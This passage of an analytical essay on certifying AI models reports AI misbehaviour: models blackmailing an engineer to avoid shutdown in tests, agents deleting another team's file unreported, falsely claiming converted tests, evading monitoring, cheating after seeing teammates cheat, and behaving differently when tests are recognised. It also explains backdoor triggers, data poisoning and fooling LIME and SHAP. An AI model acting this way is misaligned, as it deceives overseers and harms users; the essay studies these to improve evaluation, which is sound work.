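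Knowledge about the system or its surroundings can also help. If the new clinic uses the same scanner as the old ones and treats similar patients, a doctor has some reason to expect similar results. Engineers reason this way when they change a trusted design only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini thought the method was much weaker for software, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. They also considered trusting a product because its developer's earlier products succeeded. Under a uniform prior, a developer whose n earlier products all succeeded has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time, so eight good products in a row would give only a 90% chance that the ninth is good.

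### How much testing prior evidence can replace

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing a system needs, but an assessor who assumes too much could justify almost any conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this risk. An assessor can rarely defend one exact prior, but may be able to defend a statement like "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in ten million". As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the method uses the prior that gives the most cautious result among all those that fit such statements.

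Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that it is at most one in ten million. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly one in ten million. It puts the rest just above one in a million, because an unacceptable system is hardest to detect when it is only slightly unacceptable. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence is at least:

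θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

Here ε is one in ten million and r is one in a million. Setting the result to 95% gives the number of clean trials needed:

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who can justify 90% confidence beforehand needs less than a third of the three million trials that the rule of three requires. Starting out 50% sure does not reduce the number of trials. The last row shows the risk of relying on prior confidence, since an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no tests at all, and the conclusion then depends entirely on whether that confidence was justified.

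*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) uses the same approach to find the worst-case probability that software will run without failing in future. The choice of prior can matter a lot. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and it then passes n trials. In the worst case, it has about a 97% chance of passing another n, compared with about 50% under a uniform prior. The worst case is a program whose fault had about an even chance of staying hidden during the tests, since they would probably have exposed a much less reliable program.

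Few people could honestly claim to be 90% sure that a neural network never makes a mistake, but they might be that sure of a narrower claim, such as that no marker in the corner of the image can change Model A's score. If learning how Model A works raised the assessor's confidence from 80% to 90%, it would save about 900,000 trials, which is one way to measure the value of an explanation. The mathematics does not determine whether the explanation deserves that much confidence, and if the explanation is false, the hospital will do too little testing.

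### Models that change after testing

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and that neither the model nor the world changes. These assumptions are doubtful for many AI systems, especially those that developers update often.

Tests that are near-copies of each other are not independent. A developer might run three million simulated drives by making 100 small variations on each of 30,000 situations. If a fault that appears in one variation nearly always appears in the other 99, the developer has learned little more than it would from 30,000 trials, which would support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to "dangerously optimistic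 reliability claims". It proposes including doubts about independence in a conservative Bayesian calculation to see whether they make much difference.

Failures in use can also happen together. The Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles. In early April, its cars across Wuhan appeared to shut down simultaneously, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. The average failure rate per mile would be a poor guide to the danger of a fault that stops every car at once.

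An update creates a model that nobody has tested in use. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about fixes, since a fix can remove one fault and introduce a worse one. Strictly, only the trials since the last change count. Waymo's cars covered almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. If the company had replaced its software every month, a month of driving could at best have shown that each version's fatal crash rate was below about 20 per 100 million miles, 18 times RAND's figure for human drivers.

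Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, and says researchers commonly pool data this way when they study safety features from several manufacturers. It also evaluates each new version before release. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge whether Waymo has made the roads safer so far. But for a passenger getting into a car today, the pooled record is mainly evidence about how the company produces software, and only indirect evidence about the version in that car.

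The law does not always require new tests either. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system triggers a new assessment, but Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many smaller changes, including some retraining, do not. A hospital could therefore be using a model that is legally the same system it tested but has a different error rate.

Driving conditions also change, and Waymo has some evidence that its safety record holds up when they do. Waymo said in June 2026 that its record had held up as it began serving airports and expanded into Atlanta, where the roads and traffic are different. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta with 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers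 would have had a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's claim about serious crashes in Atlanta therefore depends mostly on its record in other cities.

Developers can at least check how much an update changes a model's answers. If they run the old and new versions on three million recent cases and the two give the same answer every time, the rule of three implies that they disagree on fewer than about one case in a million. The new version's error rate can be at most that much higher than the old one's. The developers don't need to know the correct answers, so this takes much less work than an ordinary test. Most updates are supposed to change some answers, though, so people would have to examine the cases where the versions differ. The limit on the error rate also applies only to the kinds of case they compared.

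## Why models with the same test results can behave differently in use

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and send the rest home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the results.

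They were worried because another of their models, a list of rules that people could read, included the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, explains that the rule was true of the patients in the records. Doctors thought pneumonia was very dangerous for people with asthma, so they treated these patients aggressively, often in intensive care. The patients also tended to seek help sooner, and as a result they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive.

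An ordinary test on past patients would not have exposed this problem, because the rule correctly predicted who had survived under the care doctors gave at the time. Learning the rule would even have raised a model's score. The neural network had trained on the same records, but nobody could read it to see whether it had learned the rule too. In a logistic regression, someone can find the weight on asthma and change it.

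Removing asthma from the network's inputs would not have been enough. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a newer kind of readable model later revealed the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease. The researchers came to believe that the neural network had learned those patterns too. They had missed them in the 1990s because the list of rules happened not to include them. A clinical trial of the kind London has in mind might also have exposed the danger, but only after some patients had gone home without the care they needed.

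### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Model B's marker resembles a problem that researchers have found in real scans. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), compares the networks' performance on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data with their performance on X-rays from outside hospitals. The networks did significantly worse on the outside X-rays in three of five comparisons. The networks also identified the hospital system, and even the department, that an X-ray came from with extremely high accuracy.

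Knowing the hospital can be enough for a respectable score. Suppose one hospital finds pneumonia in 30% of its X-rays and another, with the same number of X-rays, in only 1%. A model that ignored the lungs and simply gave every X-ray from the first hospital a higher score would have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.78 across the two hospitals. Within either hospital the figure would be 0.5, the same as guessing. (Being able to recognise a hospital doesn't prove that a network relies on it, and in two of the five comparisons the networks did not do significantly worse elsewhere.)

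Developers can sometimes remove a shortcut, but they have to suspect it first. Technicians often X-ray very ill patients from the front, with a portable machine at the bedside, and other patients from behind, so a model can use the direction of the X-ray as a clue to who is ill. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a model to ignore the direction, and it did better than a standard model at outside hospitals.

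Newer work finds that a model's performance can also drop over time at the same hospital, so a test result from one hospital may go out of date even there. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.76 on a set of patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution almost a year later.

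### Equally accurate models that differ

In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma really did survive more often, so the most accurate model had to use that pattern. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of failure structural and contrast it with underspecification, the problem Duede raised. Underspecification can occur even when the data contain everything a good model needs. Many models are then equally accurate, and which one the developers get depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights.

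One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes the disease to β others a day at the start, and stays infectious for an average of D days. While nearly everyone is still healthy, infections grow at a daily rate of:

β − 1/D

Early case counts show this rate, but not β or D separately. The rate is 0.1 if β is 0.2 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.6 and D is 2, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. Yet about 15% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting started.

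They then looked for the same effect in medical software by training ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on each of the familiar cameras but clearly differed in calibration on the new one. There were only 287 photographs from that camera, but chance would produce such a large difference in variability less than 1% of the time.

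Simpler models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 versions of a linear model that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so the versions could use different variants and still perform about equally well on British people. A version's performance on that group correlated very weakly (0.135) with its performance on people from other backgrounds.

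The size of the effect varies. In another experiment, 50 networks that differed only in their random start each classified about 76% of ordinary photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs they averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The average drop was much larger than the differences among the networks, so the random start was not the main reason they failed. But nobody could have told from the ordinary test which network would do worst on the pixelated copies.

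If an underspecified training process can produce Model A as easily as Model B, the hospital can insist on Model A without losing accuracy on its usual patients. The hospital needs a way to tell the two models apart, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use, such as tests on photographs from new cameras or on matched pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect.

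### The separation theorem

Shakhovska and colleagues proved in 2026 that a sound model and a compromised one can agree on every measure of performance that someone could calculate from the test data. Their proof constructs such a pair. Start with a model that adds up its inputs to get a score s(x) and answers yes if the score is above zero. Give it one more input, v, which is zero in every case on which anyone certifies the model. The sound model gives v no weight. The compromised model is an exact copy except that it gives v a weight W, so its score is:

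s′(x) = s(x) + W·v

Since v is zero throughout the certification data, both models produce the same scores and answers on that data, so their accuracy, calibration and confidence are also the same. When v becomes 1 in use, the compromised model's score rises by W. Suppose a patient's score would otherwise be −3, which a logistic model turns into a 5% probability of disease. If W is 8, the compromised model's score is 5, and its probability is over 99%.

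The theorem shows that for any loss of accuracy below 50 percentage points, and almost any difference in what the models rely on, there is a pair of models that looks identical in certification and differs by at least that much afterwards. Any monitor that uses only the certification results will flag the sound model exactly as often as the compromised one. Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on artificial data with W set to 8. Both models were right 82.4% of the time until v became active. The sound model's accuracy then stayed the same, while the compromised model's fell to 40.9%, which is below chance.

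The hospital's two models fit this pattern if v measures the disagreement between the clinic's marker and the signs of disease. The marker and the signs agreed in all 10,000 past cases, so v was always zero. It became nonzero when scans arrived from the new clinic.

Few inputs in real data are exactly zero in every case, so Shakhovska and colleagues also give an approximate version, in which v varies slightly in the certification data, with a standard deviation of at most ε. A typical value of v then moves the compromised model's score by only about W × ε, which changes the answer only in borderline cases. In their simulation, the difference in accuracy grew roughly in proportion to ε. For ε up to 0.1, the models differed by less than half a percentage point in coverage, which is how often a model's list of plausible answers includes the right one. The difference in what they relied on stayed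 near 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike the exact version, the approximate one makes a small difference to results on the test data, so someone who suspected v and had enough cases might detect it.

### What an outsider can still find

The theorem shows that such pairs exist, not that they are common. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a planted hidden trigger, or a sensor that becomes active only in an emergency, would have the same form. Experiments like the one with the retinal cameras are better evidence than the theorem of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

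The proof also limits the certifier to cases like those in the certification data. An outsider who could send the model any input could find the planted weight with two queries, one with v set to 0 and one with v set to 1. About a dozen more would reveal all the other weights in the artificial example. The theorem therefore rules out relying on performance figures from one set of data, however large, as the range of possible error rates for missing cases also suggested. It does not rule out all behavioural testing, since the outsider's queries use only inputs and outputs.

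Finding the right input is much harder in a larger model. If the trigger is one particular sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences to try. Knowing how the model works could help an engineer narrow the search.

But even access to the model's internals may not be enough. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in the training data of two models that predict which messages on the Telegram app people will forward widely. In the strongest version of the attack on the first, a simple linear model, adding the phrase to an unpopular message made the model call it popular 88% of the time. The model's accuracy on test messages from the same contaminated source rose from 73% to 89%, because the phrase had made the task easier. The researchers also measured how much the profile of which words mattered to the model had changed. That measure rose from 0.10 to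 0.18, but their own limit was 0.20, so the model would still have passed.

The second was a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Once the phrase was in 20% of the training messages in one category, it fooled the model 99% of the time. Coverage on clean messages barely changed. A check of which words influenced the model also missed the phrase, but Shakhovska and colleagues had run it on clean messages, which did not contain the phrase. A linear model gives a word the same weight in every message, whereas a deep network's sensitivity to a phrase may appear only when the phrase is there. Even a check that reads the internals accurately therefore has to be run on the right inputs.

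This matters for companies that use a model over the internet and never see its weights. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, under the theorem's constraints, nobody can certify such a model against this kind of failure before it is used. They recommend audits by the vendor or by independent evaluators with access to the weights, so most users would again depend on an evaluator's word. Their conclusion is right for a customer who runs a standard benchmark and looks only at the score, but too strong for one who can send any input, because the theorem's constraints no longer apply.

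The customer can also monitor the model once it is in use. A computer can compare new inputs with the certification data without anyone knowing the right answers, and this might reveal that the markers on the hospital's scans had changed. Shakhovska and colleagues tried a monitor of this kind on the Telegram messages. Its warning signal rose with the model's error rate from January to March, then levelled off while the error rate kept climbing from about 28% to 35% by May. Having the model decline the 30% of messages that looked riskiest reduced its error rate on the rest from 29% to 23%. A monitor like this is useful, but a steady signal does not show that the model is still working well.

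### What a passed test should change

The hospital can work out how much a test result tells it about shortcuts. Suppose that, judging by similar models, it thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model relies on one. Let a be the chance of a given result if the model has a shortcut, and b the chance of the same result if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a shortcut after that result is:

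0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

If models with and without shortcuts pass the test equally often, a and b are equal and cancel out, so the chance that the model uses a shortcut stays at 30%. Suppose an engineer then examines how the model works, using a structural check that reports "no shortcut" for 90% of models without one and 10% of models with one. The chance falls to 0.03/0.66, or about 4.5%, if the check reports no shortcut, and rises to about 79% if it reports one.

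| Result | Chance if there is a shortcut (a) | Chance if there is none (b) | Chance of a shortcut afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a test that both kinds pass equally often | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| Passes a test on which the shortcut helps | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| A good structural check finds nothing | 10% | 90% | 4.5% |
| A weaker structural check finds nothing | 50% | 90% | 19% |

The second row shows that passing a test can be a reason to be more suspicious of a model. If a shortcut improves the score, as the planted phrase did on Telegram, a high pass mark will favour the models that use it.

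The formula applies equally to structural and behavioural evidence. If 10% of shortcut models and 90% of sound ones would pass a trial at the new clinic, passing it also lowers the chance that the model uses a shortcut to 4.5%. The structural check is most valuable when the hospital can't run such a trial, perhaps because it doesn't know which clinics will join next. Passing a second check of the same quality would reduce the chance to about 0.5%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. Two methods that use only familiar scans could easily miss the same shortcut.

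The hospital also needs evidence for the 90% and the 10%. An engineer could plant shortcuts in some models, leave others alone, and count how often the check is right. The result might not hold for shortcuts that arise by accident, which may be harder to spot than the ones an engineer would think to plant.

### Training on cases like the test

In a recent example from language models, a better score did not mean better behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines Anthropic's models in fictional situations where a model could pursue its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

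Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when they used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% when they used a larger set of these. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

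Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These were much less like the test, because the assistant had no temptation of its own to resist. They improved the test score just as much with about one twenty-eighth as much training text. Although the two versions of the model had similar test scores, the one trained on these conversations did better in the broader audit.

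Researchers report a similar contrast between two models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like those in the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those cases.

Training on a test can therefore make the test less informative. If a model with a general tendency to misbehave becomes as likely to pass as one without it, a and b are equal again, and passing no longer changes the odds. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues describe this kind of training as risky because it hides a problem without doing much to fix it.

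They also found that a morally irrelevant detail could affect the result. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. They suspect that under another name, the model drew less on its safety training and more on fiction in its training data. If a company deployed the model under the company's brand name, it could behave worse than a test using the name Claude would suggest.

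### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the job the test was supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Anyone who checked only the free space would have counted this as a success.

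In the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and that the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. A business choosing between two agents that complete the same number of tasks would have good reason to compare their cheating rates.

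Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and the same average can describe very different agents. A rate of 8% could mean that an agent cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The second agent would be safer for most jobs but useless for jobs like those two. A rate of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which the agent cheats in 20% of runs.

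Counts of cheating can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, counts an agent as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the permitted scope of its task. Another AI model checks for this by reading the full record of what the agent thought and did. Because this monitor may overlook some cases, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. Asking the agents is not a reliable alternative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to having cheated.

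An agent's behaviour can also depend on the other agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and over 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tested each agent separately could therefore measure a cheating rate that was accurate for agents working alone but far too low for the team.

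### Models that recognise tests

Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that language models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but one that behaved better would closely resemble the compromised model in the separation theorem. The input v would represent signs of real use, such as a genuine customer's files. It would be zero in every test the model recognised and become active only in use.

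More tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of developers' training data. This makes it harder for a model to learn the answers in advance, but the model could still detect that a new question is part of a test. Developers can make their tests more like real work, though they can't easily be sure they have removed every clue.

They can also examine what models do in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted a test it could not convert. The sessions came from a public dataset and from coding work at Transluce, Zhang's organisation, so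 the rates may differ for other users and other kinds of work.

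## Whether explanations are accurate and help people judge a model

The coding agent deleted a test and falsely told its user that it had converted the test. An explanation of Model B could be false in the same way. Even a correct explanation is of little use if the doctors who read it follow the model's mistakes as often as before.

### How attribution methods work

Many explanations of a single output use feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods.

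To explain why Model B flagged a scan, LIME makes perhaps a thousand copies of the scan with different patches greyed out and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores, giving most weight to the copies that resemble the original. If the score drops whenever the marker is greyed out, the marker gets a large number in the formula. Because the patches are chosen at random, two runs on the same scan can give different explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP.

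SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's credit is the average change in the score when that feature becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. Let v(S) be the score to expect when only the features in S are known. If the only features are the signs of disease, D, and the marker, M, the marker's credit is:

½[v(M) − v(∅)] + ½[v(D, M) − v(D)]

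Let the score be 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and suppose that both models flagged 10% of past patients. For a flagged patient, v(∅) is then 0.1 and v(D, M) is 1. It is harder to say what v(D) should be, because the model needs some value for the marker and the computer has to fill one in. It could copy the marker from a random patient or from a patient with the same signs of disease. In the hospital's 10,000 scans the signs and the marker always went together, so the results depend heavily on this choice:

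| Where the missing feature comes from | Model A's credits (signs, marker) | Model B's credits (signs, marker) |
|---|---|---|
| A random patient | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.9 |
| A patient who matches on the known feature | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |

The version in the first row describes both models correctly. The other version gives the same explanation for a model that ignores the marker and a model that ignores the disease.

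Filling in from random patients works because it runs the models on combinations that never occurred in the data, such as the marker on a healthy patient's scan. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by adding a component to Model B that detects artificial scans and switches the model to using the signs of disease for them. LIME and SHAP would run the model mostly on artificial scans, so they would attribute its predictions to the signs of disease, even though Model B still used the marker for real patients.

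The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg thinks explanations can do little when the supplier and the user want different things. Jessica Hullman, who heard von Luxburg speak at a conference, gives the example of a company that would rather not reveal why it refused someone a loan. Even if the law gave that person a right to an explanation, the company could choose one that is defensible by some standard and still hides the important facts, because the available methods give such different results.

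Von Luxburg also thinks SHAP can mislead people even when the supplier is honest. SHAP provably describes a model well when its features act separately, but in a deep network they act in a huge number of combinations, and a short list of credits averages over all of them. Suppose a model warns about two drugs that are dangerous only when taken together. SHAP would give each drug half the credit for the warning, and a doctor who read the list might think each drug was somewhat dangerous by itself.

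### When explanations disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks. The median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they may be computing different quantities, as the two versions of SHAP do. The paper recommends checking for this before drawing conclusions.

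Small technical choices can also change explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of replacing a continuous measurement, such as age, with a few broad bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% of cases the prediction stayed the same while the SHAP credits changed a lot. The changes mostly affected the size of the credits, not which feature came first, so they would matter less to someone who only wanted to know the main influence.

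Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose a test for explanations. Each method must give similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for clearly different ones. Several methods with the same purpose should then agree with each other. Let X(z) and Y(z) be two methods' explanations of the same case, and let d measure how far apart they are once someone has put them in a common format. The methods agree if:

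d(X(z), Y(z)) < ε

The tolerance ε depends on the context.

Some popular methods give similar explanations for things that should be explained differently. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Researchers found that many kinds of saliency map look very similar for a trained network and an untrained one with random weights, so these maps can reveal little about what the trained network learned. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an example of very similar maps for two radically different classifications.

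Schuster and Boge suggest that people can usually measure how similar two models are by comparing their outputs. Model A and Model B have identical outputs on the 10,000 old scans, so the test would require similar explanations for them, and a method that correctly found the difference would fail it. The hospital would have to compare the models on other scans or by their internal workings, which Schuster and Boge allow.

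They also accept that methods can agree and all be wrong. Consistency is therefore more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them.

### How much a weak method is worth

A structural check that missed only 10% of shortcuts could lower the chance that a model relies on one from 30% to about 4.5%. Suppose the hospital uses a weaker method that reports "no shortcut" for 70% of models that have one and 90% of models that don't. If it finds nothing, the chance of a shortcut becomes:

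(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 25%

The hospital has learned very little. If the method does report a shortcut, the chance that there is one rises to about 56%, which is a good reason to investigate. A method this weak is therefore more useful for flagging a possible shortcut than for ruling one out.

Bringing the chance below 4.5% would take nine such methods that all found nothing, and nine would be enough only if their errors were independent. LIME and many versions of SHAP work by altering the input, so a model built to recognise altered scans could fool both.

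### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that because explanations can be unreliable, people should prefer models they can read directly. Her best-known example is a substitute for COMPAS that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A prisoner could see at once which rule applied to her and whether the court had counted her offences correctly.

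London's case for accuracy counts against this proposal only if readable models are less accurate. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between readability and accuracy, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection. These results are encouraging for decisions based on a table of facts about a person, but they don't show that a short list of rules would work for a scan, which contains millions of pixels.

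A model with a simple form can also be hard to read. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) reports that people can tell fake hotel reviews from real ones at most 62% of the time, while a linear classifier does so about 87% of the time. Such a classifier may simply add up a weight for each word, but a person might have to read thousands of weights to follow it. Ferrario and Loi doubt that a decision tree with a thousand branching points is any more interpretable than other models.

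Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen defend a position close to Rudin's. As Nicholson Price recounts in the law journal Jotwell, they call after-the-fact explanations "insincere", because a second, simpler algorithm supplies a plausible reason that may not be the real one. Someone who is refused parole and given only a plausible reason cannot tell what to change before the next hearing. People who compare their explanations may find that they conflict, and trust the system less. Nobody can use such an explanation to check whether the real rule is racist. Babic and Cohen would require readable models where fair procedure or democratic freedom is at stake, but might accept opaque ones in much of medicine if they perform better.

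They argue in part that an explanation simple enough to understand cannot fully match a model too complex to understand. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if a second model were completely faithful to the first, the first would no longer be a black box. This is true of complete explanations, but an incomplete one can still be accurate. Even if Model B had fifty million weights, "it responds only to the marker" would be a short, true and very useful description of it. The difficulty is finding out whether such a description is true.

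### Reasoning that language models write down

A language model can give an explanation in words. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that suggests one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models are more faithful than other language models, but the paper still describes them as "far from perfect".

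This doesn't mean that 80% of all written reasoning is false. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to finish a long calculation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer. METR argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it is unfaithful by the usual tests.

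Other tests alter the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers remove the reasoning, reword it, insert a mistake into it or replace it with meaningless filler, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model probably didn't need it. The reasoning could still be sound, just as a student who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a correct proof.

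*Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. So a hospital couldn't assume that a model whose reasoning was faithful on exam questions would reason as faithfully about patients. The paper also warns that a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the gap between what models write while thinking and what they write in the answer the user reads.

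A user can check a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose a model writes that it rejected a loan application because the applicant's income was too low. The bank could raise the income in the application, change nothing else and run the model again. If the model still rejects the application, the stated reason was at best incomplete. *Position* (2026) proposes a test of this kind and suggests training models to pass it. The test would not expose a factor the model never mentioned, such as the applicant's name. Training on the test also risks repeating what Kutasov and colleagues found with the blackmail tests, where a better score did not mean better behaviour elsewhere.

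### What researchers can learn from inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the parts of a neural network combine to produce its outputs. Buijsman thinks it comes closer than attribution methods to what philosophers mean by explanation. He cites 2024 work at Anthropic that isolated parts of a language model that cause particular behaviour. Changing those parts changes the behaviour, though not always as intended.

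Experiments like this can show that part of the network influences an output. If engineers found a component in Model B that responds to the marker, switched it off and saw the flags disappear, they would have strong evidence of a shortcut, and perhaps a way to repair it.

Showing that a network has no shortcut is much harder. In a model that adds up five test results, engineers can tell that a result makes no difference if its weight is zero. In a deep network, they might find a component in Model A that responds to diseased tissue and still miss a second route from the corner of the image to the score. To rule that out, they would have to account for every route, on every kind of scan the model might be given. The components also interact in so many ways that, as Buijsman notes, people struggle to predict the effects of changing one.

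So interpretability research can reveal particular faults in a model, but it cannot yet show that a large deployed model has none. Even if it could, the finding would apply only to the version the researchers examined. Afroogh and colleagues think people should rely mainly on experts who verify a system's performance, and treat work on its internals as technical analysis, not as a way to win users' trust. That makes sense where experts can collect the right test cases, but where they can't, even partial knowledge of the model's internals may suggest which cases to create.

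### Whether people follow models at the right times

If a doctor can overrule a model, the accuracy of the final decision depends on when she does so. Researchers often measure two rates: how often people switch to the AI's advice when they were wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

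In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered, saw advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answer. They earned more for each correct answer. According to Buijsman, accuracy in the control group was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it, and participants kept their original answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI.

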